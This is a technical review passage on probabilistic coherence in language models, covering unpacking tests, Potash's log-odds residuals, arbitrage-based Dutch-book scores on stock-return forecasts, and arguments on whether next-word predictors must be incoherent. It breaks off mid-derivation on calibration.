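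Noh and colleagues compare this pattern to human subadditivity. It resembles only the second step, from the list to its parts, because they had no general description to compare with the list. Their models also choose among fixed options instead of writing text. Chat-style vision models from the Qwen3-VL family did no better when they read the probabilities of the option letters. Between 23% and 31% of these models' merged options got a probability at least 5 points lower than that of the most likely member, but the models were also very sensitive to the order of the options.

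### The evidence for human-like subadditivity

There is very little evidence that language models show human-like subadditivity. No published study appears to have given them the car fault tree, the causes of death or the lists of typical and atypical diseases. The four old models tested by Zhu and Griffiths gave the parts of an event a higher total than the whole, but random error or a prior could also produce this result. In the one experiment that compared a general description with a list, the difference was in the opposite direction from the one subadditivity predicts.

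The evidence can seem stronger than it is because "subadditivity" has more than one meaning. Petridis and colleagues, for example, use it for pairs such as "likely" and "unlikely" whose numbers don't total 100, though they point out that this differs from unpacking an event. A search for the word would therefore find both complement gaps and comparisons of wholes with their parts.

A convincing test would need to ask for the probability of an event described in general terms, of the same event described as a list of its parts, and of each part separately. It would also need a paraphrase condition and both typical and atypical examples.

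### Direct answers and weighted sums

Researchers have much better data on the version with conditions, mainly from Potash. Each of his items gives a model some records and asks about an event that depends on a hidden fact. In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. The model is told that 65% of sources are careful, that careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and that claims of this kind are true 30% of the time.

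The model gives five probabilities in separate calls. They are the probability that the plant will close, the probabilities that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful or careless, and the probability of closure in each case. The correct answers are 0.307 for closure, 0.258 and 0.742 for the newspaper, and 0.114 and 0.374 for closure in the two cases. They fit together:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

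Other items involve a machine with three possible faults, or batteries that workers charged in two different ways. The hardest items come from HoVer, a collection of claims that take several facts to check. Potash had a language model replace the names in these claims with invented ones so that the tested models couldn't answer from memory. Some items state every number, while others use phrases such as "usually". Every question has a known true probability, so Potash can measure coherence and accuracy separately. All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts.

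#### The log-odds residual

Potash calls the weighted sum the decomposition, D, and measures its distance from the direct answer in log-odds. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and the residual is

r = logit(direct answer) − logit(D).

If a model's direct answer is 0.35 and its decomposition gives 0.307, the residual in log-odds is about +0.20. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Log-odds give more weight to differences near the ends of the scale, so going from 1% to 2% counts about as much as going from 33% to 50%. Potash treats answers below 1% as 1% and answers above 99% as 99%, because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite.

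To isolate persistent incoherence, Potash asked a subset of the items in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". The residual for item i and wording k is

r_ik = μ_i + e_ik,

where μ_i is the item's stable residual and e_ik is the noise from that wording. The variance among an item's three residuals, averaged over items, estimates the noise variance σ².

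Averaging the three residuals for an item leaves a third of this variance. The correction subtracts it:

persistent residual² = average of (mean residual per item)² − σ²/3.

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both have a mean absolute residual of 0.26, and their noise is similar, at 0.53 and 0.50. The correction lowers GLM's persistent residual from about 0.33 to 0.11, but Gemini's only from about 0.40 to 0.28. Averaging over enough wordings would therefore remove most of GLM's incoherence but leave much of Gemini's.

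#### Results for seven models

All columns except the last are in log-odds. A positive lean means that the direct answers were higher than the decompositions on average.

| Model | Mean absolute residual | Persistent residual | Wording noise | Lean | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | +0.01 | 500 |
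| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | +0.08 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | +0.05 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | −0.11 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | −0.07 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | +0.14 | 1,100 |

The 95% confidence interval for the persistent residual excludes zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. The intervals are wide because this part of the study used only 57 items. For example, the estimate for Opus is 0.00, but its interval reaches 0.14. DeepSeek was nearly exact on most items but far off on a few. Its persistent residual is therefore higher than its mean absolute residual, because the persistent residual is a root mean square, which gives more weight to large values.

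The models' judgments were almost coherent on the synthetic items that stated every number, where no model's mean residual was above 0.055. Verbal descriptions alone didn't cause much incoherence either, since six of the seven models stayed at or below 0.11 on the verbal fault-diagnosis items. The largest residuals came from the verbal HoVer items, with means of 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. In these items, the event combines several claims, and the hidden fact may link two of them.

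The models' direct answers did not all differ from their decompositions in the same direction, which also counts against a shared human-like habit of overestimating combinations of claims. On the verbal HoVer items, DeepSeek's direct answers were 0.19 above its decompositions on average and Gemini's were 0.32 below. Within most models, the persistent residuals came mainly from differences between items, so subtracting a fixed amount from every answer would remove little of the incoherence.

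Reasoning length did not predict coherence. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, but the seven models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each item within each model. Wordings that led to more reasoning were not reliably more or less coherent, with correlations between −0.08 and +0.13. Because this comparison relies on natural variation in reasoning length at one effort setting per model, it doesn't show what would happen if a tester switched reasoning off.

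#### Larger residuals, larger errors

For every model, items with larger residuals tended to have larger errors in the direct answer. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, and the direct answer's average error in log-odds. The last column gives the share of all items on which the decomposition was closer to the truth than the direct answer.

| Model | Correlation of residual size with error | Error when the residual is at most 0.1 | Error when the residual is over 0.5 | Decomposition closer |
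|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 (2 cases) | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 (4 cases) | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 (16 cases) | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 (20 cases) | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 (25 cases) | 49% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 (26 cases) | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 (32 cases) | 44% |

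Part of this link is arithmetic. Let e₁ be the error of the direct answer and e₂ the error of the decomposition, both in log-odds. The true value cancels when we subtract one answer from the other, so the residual is r = e₁ − e₂. If the residual is 0.5, at least one error must be 0.25 or more in magnitude.

The same equation makes the sizes of r and e₁ correlate even when the two errors are independent. If e₁ and e₂ are also normally distributed and equally large on average, the Pearson correlation is about 0.46. Rank correlations differ somewhat, but Potash's range of 0.40 to 0.62 is close enough that the equation alone could account for much of the correlation. Errors that the two answers share would lower the 0.46 baseline because they cancel in the residual, while a mix of easy and hard items would raise it.

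Shared errors also make a small residual weak evidence that the answers are accurate. When the two answers agreed to within 0.1, the direct answer was still wrong by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. Some of this error comes from the verbal items, where a model may reasonably take "usually" to mean a different number from the one Potash used.

Users cannot tell from a large residual which answer to trust. Among cases with residuals over 0.5, the decomposition was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. Across all items, it was closer in fewer than half of cases for every model. The decomposition combines at least four answers, and an error in any of them can carry over into the result.

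Answers about the parts can still give the right probability when the direct answer is wrong. One item gave a table of 300 batteries and asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever production line it came from. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, the success rate among the batteries that workers had charged slowly. Most of those came from the older line, whose slowly charged batteries did better. DeepSeek's separate answers about the two lines were all correct and implied the right probability, 0.605.

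### Whole populations and subgroups

Other evidence is more favourable to weighted sums. Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, applied the law of total probability to populations. They split a population in two and kept splitting each part until they had many small groups. They asked language models about each group, averaged the answers, weighted by each group's share of the population, and compared the result with the models' direct estimate for the whole population.

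Coherent estimates would be the same however finely one splits the population, but Wolf and colleagues found widespread violations in leading models. They also found a pattern they call the macro fallacy, in which estimates rebuilt from small groups often matched human data better than direct estimates when the models answered as members of particular groups. This held across different ways of splitting the population and different estimation tasks. Wolf and colleagues conclude that models contain relevant information about subgroups but don't reliably use it when asked about the whole.

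This seems to conflict with Potash's finding that decompositions were usually no better than direct answers, but the tasks are very different. Potash's prompts contain all the evidence, and a good direct answer requires a calculation. Answering a question about public opinion depends on information from the model's training data, and naming a group may bring out information that the general question does not.

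The improvement could also arise without accurate information about the groups. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared answers from three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than the survey's average answer applied to every group.

Both results can be true because errors about groups may cancel out in the total. Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of another, equally large group support a policy, and a model estimates 55% and 45%. Each estimate is off by 15 points, while a guess of 50% for both groups would be off by only 10. Yet the estimate for the whole population rebuilt from the model's two answers is 50%, which is exactly right. A better estimate for the whole is therefore only weak evidence that the model's estimates for the parts are accurate.

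Averaging many answers also reduces random error, so an estimate rebuilt from 16 groups has an advantage over a single direct answer even if the model ignores the group descriptions. A fair comparison would use the average of 16 direct answers, each to a different wording of the question.

### Several estimates of one probability

Asking for several estimates in a single reply might give the benefit of averaging with fewer queries. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for five estimates of the same quantity, each with a weight, and used the weighted mean. This differs from unpacking because the five numbers are alternative guesses about one event, not probabilities for its parts. None of the five main experiments compares a general description with a list of cases.

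In one experiment, Jhang told models what had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates instead of one raised the error of gpt-oss-120b by about 10 points but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 5.5 by about 4. In a later experiment, asking for weights raised the average error on problems with known probabilities by 2.75 points, while taking a weighted rather than a simple mean of the same five numbers changed it by only about 0.05 points. The request evidently changed the estimates themselves, which affected the error much more than the choice of mean did. The model also writes each estimate with the earlier ones in its context, so their errors are less likely to cancel than those of separate answers.

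The study's conjunction experiment is more relevant to tests of wholes and parts. It asked models for the probability of an unlikely statement and of a combination containing it, either in separate calls or together. Separate calls raised the combination's probability relative to the single statement's by 2.3 to 3.4 points in four setups: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two effort levels. Asking the questions together therefore makes models look slightly more coherent, as it did in complement tests.

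Answers can look coherent without being more accurate. When three options covered every possibility, Jhang also let models give all three probabilities in one reply, then rescaled them to sum to 1. This reduced one measure of error, but there was no confirmed gain in accuracy.

### Faults in the questions

A coherent model can fail any of these tests if the parts are badly chosen, most obviously if they overlap. Suppose the probability that a strike delays a project is 0.2, the probability that a steel shortage delays it is 0.3, and the probability that both do is 0.1. The probability of a delay from at least one of these causes is 0.4, but the two parts add up to 0.5. A tester who missed the overlap would mistakenly report subadditivity.

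Missing cases have the opposite effect. If there is a further 0.1 probability that other causes alone delay the project, the true probability of a delay is 0.5. The two named parts also total 0.5, so the overlap and the missing cases cancel out, and a coherent model passes a badly written test by accident. A correct set of parts would be a strike (0.2), a shortage without a strike (0.2), and a delay with neither of these causes (0.1). These descriptions are clumsy, and the negations in them may affect the answers. Dates and numerical ranges are easier to divide without overlaps or gaps.

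Overlap is harder to notice when the model writes the parts itself. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites a finding by Wang and Stengel-Eskin that when models list several candidate answers with a confidence for each, the confidences often sum to more than 1. Such a total may be coherent if two candidates are the same answer in different words.

A list can also add information. The question "Will the bridge open late, because of the cracks found in March or for some other reason?" mentions cracks that the shorter question doesn't, so a coherent model should raise its probability. Even without new facts, naming a cause may suggest that the person asking considers it plausible. Tversky and Koehler's phone-number question ruled out that inference.

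A tester could give the model the same background facts with both questions. But if the background already names every case, the list can't bring any new ones to mind, which was the problem with the three labels. As a compromise, the tester could give the relevant facts in both prompts, without listing the cases in that background, and state in both that a program chose the wording at random.

Conditions also need careful wording, because a model given "Suppose the newspaper is careful" might still assign some probability to the newspaper being careless. Potash therefore told the models to suppose that they had learned the condition from "a completely reliable check". He used only this phrasing, so the residuals could partly depend on it.

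Rounding becomes a serious problem when there are many small parts. Xiong and colleagues report that most of the confidence levels models state are multiples of 5%. If a bridge has a 24% chance of opening in 2027, spread evenly over the twelve months, each month has a 2% chance. A model that uses only multiples of 5% must state this as 0% or 5%. If it gives the same answer for every month, the total is 0% or 60%.

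Finer scales have the same problem to a lesser degree. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and Li and colleagues cite an audit in which it never returned 0 in 2.4 million answers. Its probabilities for forty nearly impossible parts would therefore total at least 0.40. A tester can reduce the problem by using a few large parts, or by asking for frequencies out of 10,000 where the model can give them.

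## Dutch-book scores for sets of forecasts

The complement and unpacking tests each check one equation. A tester who has asked about many related events usually wants one score for the whole set. The standard method treats the stated probabilities as betting prices and calculates how much a bettor could be guaranteed to win, whichever events occur.

### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of p. At that price, a bet on the event costs p dollars and pays one dollar if the event happens. A bettor can buy such bets from the model or sell them to it. A Dutch book is a set of these bets that makes the model lose whatever happens. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states de Finetti's theorem as an equivalence between two conditions on a finite set of stated probabilities:

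- No Dutch book exists against them.
- Some single probability distribution could have produced them all.

In the Trump example, a bettor can sell the model a bet on Trump for $0.50 and a bet on someone else for $0.70. Exactly one of the bets pays out $1.00, so the bettor keeps $0.20 of the $1.20 collected. If the probabilities had been 0.5 and 0.3, the bettor could have bought both bets for $0.80 and collected $1.00.

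Coherent prices rule out a guaranteed profit. Suppose the model's prices are 0.4 for Trump and 0.6 for someone else, and the bettor buys x bets on Trump and y bets on someone else, where a negative number means selling. The bettor's profit is 0.6(x − y) if Trump wins and −0.4(x − y) if he loses, so a gain in one case means a loss in the other. For larger sets, if one distribution produced all the prices, every bet has an expected profit of zero under it, and so does any combination of bets. A combination that won in every outcome would have a positive expected profit, so there can't be one. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved this direction in 1955, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*.

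Andrews points out that if no Dutch book exists against a set of answers, those same answers will pass any other coherence test. Asking one more question could still reveal a fault.

### Sets that pass in pieces

A set of forecasts can be incoherent even if every small group within it is coherent. When the forecaster gives each of three candidates a probability of 0.5, any two answers are coherent, because the third candidate might have no chance, but all three together are incoherent. With ten candidates at 1/9 each, the incoherence appears only when all ten answers are checked together. No fixed group size is therefore large enough to detect incoherence in every set.

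*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) orders coherence checks by how many events the bettor may combine. As that number grows, the guaranteed profit either stays the same or rises. Checking all groups of a fixed size remains manageable as the set grows, but checking a whole set is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on all large cases. The number of possible outcomes makes the problem hard, since thirty unrelated yes/no events can turn out in more than a billion ways. Paleka and colleagues check only small groups, using ten rules that each link two to four questions.

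### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, avoid the problem by choosing events with few possible outcomes, which lets them check the whole set at once. Number the events i and the possible outcomes j. Let M_ij be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't, let p_i be the model's probability for event i, and let b_i be the bettor's stake on it, negative for a bet against. The bettor's profit in outcome j is

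Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i).

The arbitrage profit is the best worst case the bettor can arrange:

maximum over stakes with Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1 of [minimum over outcomes j of Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i)].

The limit on total stakes is needed because the bettor could otherwise double the profit by doubling every bet, so there would be no maximum. Finding the maximum profit under this limit is a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

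The same number has a second meaning that doesn't involve betting. Suppose the outcomes have probabilities π_j, so that event i has the coherent probability q_i = Σ_j M_ij π_j. The bettor's worst single outcome is exactly as bad as the worst mixture of outcomes, because an average can't be lower than its lowest part. The bettor is therefore maximizing Σ_i b_i (q_i − p_i) against the least favourable q. A minimax theorem allows us to reverse the order and choose q first. The bettor then does best by putting the whole stake on the event where q and p differ most, which gives

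arbitrage profit = minimum over coherent q of [maximum over events i of |q_i − p_i|].

In other words, suppose we adjust the forecasts to make them coherent while keeping the largest adjustment as small as possible. The arbitrage profit equals that largest adjustment. Dragonevskiy traces this equivalence to Schervish and colleagues (2002) and De Bona and Finger (2015).

In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, the model forecast a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two parts total 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the whole, so the answers are superadditive.

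The bettor buys a third of a bet on each part for a total of $0.2611 and sells a third of a bet on the whole for $0.2722. If the return is between −1 and 1, the bet on one of the parts pays what the bettor owes on the whole. Otherwise, none of the bets pays. The bettor keeps $0.0111 either way, a sure profit of 0.011 per unit staked. Under the second reading, raising both parts by 0.0111 and lowering the whole by 0.0111 makes the three answers coherent. They become 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056.

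The score is a third of the contradiction because the bettor has to divide the stake among three events. For a complement pair, the arbitrage profit is half the complement gap, or 0.10 in the Trump example. The ten candidates' probabilities of 1/9 each sum to 0.11 more than 1, but their score is only 0.011, the same as in the stock example. The score therefore measures how far off individual answers must be, so a contradiction spread over many events gets a small score.

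### A bookmaker who changes the price

Paleka and colleagues limit the profit differently. Their imaginary bookmaker changes the price as the bettor trades, so each additional bet is less profitable. If the bettor moves the price of an event from p₀ to p, the bettor earns ln(p/p₀) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) if it doesn't.

Let a be the model's probability for an event and b its probability for the opposite. The second answer implies a probability of c = 1 − b for the event. The bettor moves both prices until they match a single probability p, and earns

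- ln(p/a) + ln(p/c) if the event happens
- ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) + ln((1 − p)/(1 − c)) if it doesn't.

The first amount rises with p and the second falls, so the guaranteed profit is highest where they are equal. This happens when the log-odds of p are the average of the log-odds of a and c. Substituting that p into either line gives

profit = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For answers of 0.5 and 0.6, this is −2 ln(0.4472 + 0.5477) = 0.010, which is the threshold for failing a check in the o1-mini tests. Paleka and colleagues also propose a measure they call frequentist, shown in the last column below.

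| Event, opposite | Complement gap | Profit per unit staked | Logarithmic-market profit | Frequentist measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.51 | +0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.5, 0.6 | +0.10 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.14 |
| 0.89, 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.30 |

The last two pairs have the same profit per unit staked, but their logarithmic scores differ by a factor of almost six. In the last pair, the two answers imply that the event has either an 11% or a 1% chance of not happening. Insurance against the event not happening would have very different premiums at those two probabilities, but similar premiums at 50% and 60%. Paleka and colleagues consider it counterintuitive to score the two pairs equally.

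The logarithmic score also grows much faster with the size of the contradiction. For small gaps it is roughly the squared gap divided by 4p(1 − p), so a gap ten times as large scores about a hundred times as much, and a few large contradictions can dominate a model's average. The score per unit staked is easier to interpret, since 0.05 always means that the nearest coherent forecast differs from the model's by five percentage points on some answer. But Paleka and colleagues can apply the logarithmic score to conditional questions by cancelling the bet if the condition doesn't occur.

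The frequentist measure compares the gap with the noise of an imaginary forecaster who simulates the future many times and reports how often the event happens. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)).

The threshold is 0.129, which corresponds to 400 simulations and a 99% confidence level. The number of simulations sets how strict the test is and isn't an estimate of how much any real model varies between runs.

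### Fifteen models on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each a single stock on one date between August and December 2025. The prompt listed the stock's previous 60 daily returns in standard deviations without naming the company. The next day's return could fall into one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or at least 1. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, not counting the impossible event and the certain one. The models estimated the probability of each event in a separate session, to four decimal places, so rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

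Average profits ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's forecasts coherent would require changing at least one answer per stock-day by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than much newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The profit for GPT-OSS-120B was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six.

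The models' Brier scores were much closer together, between 0.197 and 0.216. Andrews and Sarkar conclude that coherence varies more than accuracy, but the spreads of the two scores aren't directly comparable because most of the Brier score here comes from uncertainty in the outcomes. If returns followed a bell curve, even a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each range of returns would score about 0.205. A better comparison is how many pairs of models could be distinguished by each score. Of the 105 pairs, 101 could be distinguished by arbitrage profit and 32 by Brier score.

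More coherent models also tended to have better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found that the correlation depended heavily on which rule they checked. The task may have strengthened this link. In the worked example, the three answers are exactly 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, so the model had probably counted how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range and made a mistake. A model that counts correctly and reports the shares will be coherent, and because daily returns are so hard to predict, its Brier score will also be about as good as anyone can get. Few other forecasting questions come with a table that makes both so easy. Some of the newer models may also have seen the actual returns in training, which would improve both scores, though the narrow range of Brier scores suggests that they memorized little.

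The 14 events can also reveal the pull toward one half, which a complement test misses. Under the noise model, the four single ranges would total 1 + 2d, and a bettor could earn at least d/2 per unit by betting against all four. The average profit for GPT-OSS-120B was 0.002, so d can be at most about 0.004, far below the human figure of about 0.25.

#### Harder sets of events

The arbitrage profit can't fall when a tester adds events to a set, so a higher score on a larger set doesn't by itself mean that the new questions were harder. When Andrews and Sarkar added 16 combined events about two stocks, such as both falling sharply, the profit rose by 0.0024. To separate the effect of the number of events from that of the links between them, they compared sets of eight events, each with the four ranges for one stock and four combinations of ranges for both stocks. In the "linked" sets, the four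 combinations added up to one of the single-stock ranges, as in a sum-of-parts test. In the "dispersed" sets, they didn't add up to anything in the set. The profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison across two days.

The method doesn't require outcomes, so it also works for distant events. Andrews and Sarkar asked about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead and found profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. These profits are similar to one another and about four times the profit for the next day.

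### Asking together, averaging and irrelevant remarks

The other experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. Each changed one thing about the questions on the next day's return.

| Change | Arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Ask about an event and its opposite in one prompt | Lower |
| Ask about two events that aren't opposites in one prompt | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events in one prompt | Almost zero |
| Average the answers from up to five runs | Slightly lower |
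| State how many past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count the returns itself, then use its judgment | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Add an irrelevant remark | Higher for most remarks, up to about tenfold |

Asking about all 14 events together left about as much incoherence as rounding would produce. Combining questions doesn't always help, though, because prompts with two loosely related events made the answers less coherent. The benefit seems to come from combining events whose probabilities constrain one another. Andrews and Sarkar don't expect ordinary users to ask about a complete list of events, so they regard separate questions as the more realistic test.

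Averaging the answers from five runs barely reduced the score. Andrews and Sarkar explain that there was little randomness to remove, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs, and conclude that randomness wasn't the main cause of the incoherence. This doesn't quite follow, because averaging lowers the score only when errors in different runs partly cancel, which they seldom do when random errors are rare. Suppose the model miscounts one day in one of five runs, so that one answer is off by 1/60. The profit is 0.0083 in that run and zero in the others, for an average of 0.0017. If the tester averages the answers first, the error shrinks to a fifth and the profit is again 0.0017.

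The identical answers don't rule out rare mistakes. If 5% of the answers vary and the variation is spread evenly, about half of the stock-days will have at least one varying answer among the 14 events, which is close to the 48 stock-days with a profit of at least 0.001. Occasional miscounting could explain much of this model's small incoherence, and would also explain why stating the counts in the prompt helped.

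Miscounting does not explain the effect of the irrelevant remarks as easily. Answers became significantly less coherent when the person asking mentioned having had coffee, being scared about the stock, having invested 10% of their savings in it, or having a phone battery at 70%. The largest increases in incoherence came from a remark expressing optimism and from one in which the person admits knowing little about forecasting but has a gut feeling of "around 70%".

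A remark containing a number such as 70% can raise the score substantially because it accompanies the questions about every event. If each answer moves 5% of the way toward 0.7, the probabilities of the four ranges total 1.09 instead of 1, and betting against all four earns 0.0225 per unit, about ten times the model's usual score. The remark about coffee contains no such number and may simply distract the model, but the experiment can't establish this. Some of the other remarks arguably contain information, since an optimistic person might have a reason for their optimism, but even then the model should raise some probabilities and lower others to compensate.

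These results come from one model and one kind of question. Andrews and Sarkar note that the ranking of the 15 models might also change with a different prompt.

### Betting against a system that doesn't bet

A language model that answers forecasting questions has no money to lose, so it isn't obvious why a Dutch book against it should matter. Philosophers have also debated whether Dutch books matter for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways an incoherent person could avoid a loss. They could refuse to bet, or they could meet a bookmaker who takes the wrong side of every bet, giving them a sure gain. They might also accept each bet separately but not all of them together. For example, someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus might risk two dollars on either of two bets, but not on both, because they might then have to walk home.

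Many philosophers treat the Dutch book as a sign of a deeper fault. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926 that an incoherent person's choices would depend on the exact form in which someone offered the options. Framing tests look for this dependence. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), Christensen locates the fault in the beliefs themselves. He compares being more confident of P than of "P or Q" with the logical mistake of believing P while disbelieving "P or Q". One objection, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that beliefs alone can't make a bet fair, since fairness also depends on what the person values.

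This objection matters less for a score than for a theory of rationality. On the second reading, the arbitrage profit measures the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, which is the same whether or not anyone bets. Andrews and Sarkar likewise make no claim about what the model believes. The model's users, however, can lose money. If one department of a company plans around a 50% chance that a merger succeeds and another around a 70% chance that it fails, at least one of them is using a wrong number.

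The betting argument also assumes that all the prices come from one party. Andrews recommends giving the model the same role, such as weather forecaster, throughout a set of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

### Must a next-word predictor be exploitable?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models are incoherent because of how they work, and that more computing power won't fix this. When asked how likely an event is, a model predicts which number is likely to come next in the text. Goldstein thinks this is fundamentally different from estimating the event's probability.

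In his example, A and B can't both happen. The model divides its token probabilities among three opinions about them, each of which is coherent.

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First opinion | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second opinion | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third opinion | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most likely answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

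If the model always gives its most likely answer, its answers on A and on B match the first opinion. On "A or B", the other two opinions agree and their combined weight exceeds the first's, so the model answers 30%. With bets that pay $100, it will buy a bet on A for $30 and a bet on B for $40, and sell a bet on "A or B" for $30. It loses $40 whatever happens, or 0.133 per unit staked. A person with the same three opinions would report the weighted averages, which are coherent. Goldstein adds that sampling answers at random makes the problem worse, because the model can then give different probabilities for the same question.

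The argument requires uncertainty about which number the model will give. In Goldstein's construction, the most likely opinion must have a weight below one half. He expects this to be normal because people disagree in the training text and training penalizes extreme predictions. He also considers further training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, irrelevant to the argument, which seems to be its weakest point. If a developer rewards the stated number according to its Brier score, the best answer for A is the weighted average, 21%, and the model can learn to give that number almost every time. GPT-OSS-120B's answers don't fit the assumption well either, since 95% of them were the same in all five runs.

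Goldstein's argument also suggests that when a model samples its answers, averaging many of them should remove this kind of incoherence, because their average approaches the weighted average. Averaging had little effect on GPT-OSS-120B, which is some evidence that his mechanism wasn't a large part of its incoherence, though five runs are too few to rule that out. Even if every next-word predictor can be exploited in separate sessions, the loss can evidently be as small as a fifth of a cent per dollar staked.

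The near-zero result for joint elicitation is consistent with Goldstein's argument, because he accepts that the barrier disappears within one conversation. A model that has already given 30% for A and 40% for B has both numbers in its context and can answer 70% for "A or B". He suggests that any coherent agent may exist only within a single conversation. On this view, Andrews and Sarkar found one coherent agent when they asked all 14 questions together and 14 different ones when they asked them separately.

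Dragonevskiy reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. The first author wrote 60% of the text in one style and 40% of the text in another. A perfect text predictor will give the claim a probability of 0.6 when a question is in the first style and 0.4 when it is in the second. A bettor can buy a bet on the claim at 0.4, sell it at 0.6 and keep the difference. More training data wouldn't close this gap, since the predictor is already perfect.

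Dragonevskiy agrees that the predictor does nothing wrong by responding to style, since style is evidence about who wrote the text. But he points out that a user's choice of language or format is not evidence about whether the claim is true, so a perfect imitator of text differs from a forecaster whose answers don't depend on the wording. He proposes using the arbitrage profit in training to get such a forecaster.

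His measurements only partly fit this account. He read first-token probabilities from four small open-weight models, and his main measure combined several kinds of check within a single question format. The median profit was below 0.03 for every model, under the threshold he had set in advance for abandoning the project. He found larger contradictions when he compared a yes/no question in Russian with a true/false question in English. The average profit was 0.15 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 0.02 for the middle one and 0.06 for the largest (7 billion parameters). He made this comparison only after seeing the main result, and he found several faults in how his formats recorded answers, so the evidence is weaker than a planned test would have provided.

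The low scores within one format should also be read with some caution, because the 7-billion-parameter model was almost certain of nearly every answer, which makes coherence easy. On questions about which mountain is higher or which river is longer, however, it gave contradictory answers with certainty. Bets on negations and paraphrases had median profits of 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a pair of answers.

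Joint elicitation can't show whether a model gives the same probabilities in every session. When a single prompt lists all 14 events, GPT-OSS-120B can assign any probabilities to the four ranges and add them to get the other ten. Its answers could therefore be coherent within each session but differ between sessions. A tester could check this by requesting the full list in several sessions, each with a different irrelevant remark or language, and calculating the arbitrage profit across sessions.

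## Does incoherence predict miscalibration?

A nonzero average complement gap implies a definite amount of miscalibration. For other kinds of incoherence, only experiments can show whether incoherence and miscalibration occur together, and the results for people and language models are mixed.

### The exact link

Take a question set that contains every event together with its opposite. Exactly one question in each pair resolves to yes, so half of the whole set does, whatever happens. If a model answers a for an event and b for its opposite, its average forecast for the pair is (a + b)/2, and it should be 1/2. The difference is

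(a + b)/2 − 1/2 = (a + b − 1)/2,

which is half the complement gap. Over the whole set, the forecasts are therefore too high on average by exactly half the mean gap.

This gives a minimum for the calibration error. Sort the forecasts into bins, and let w be a bin's share of all forecasts, f its average forecast and q the share of its events that happened. Adding up w(f − q) over the bins gives the average overestimate, so

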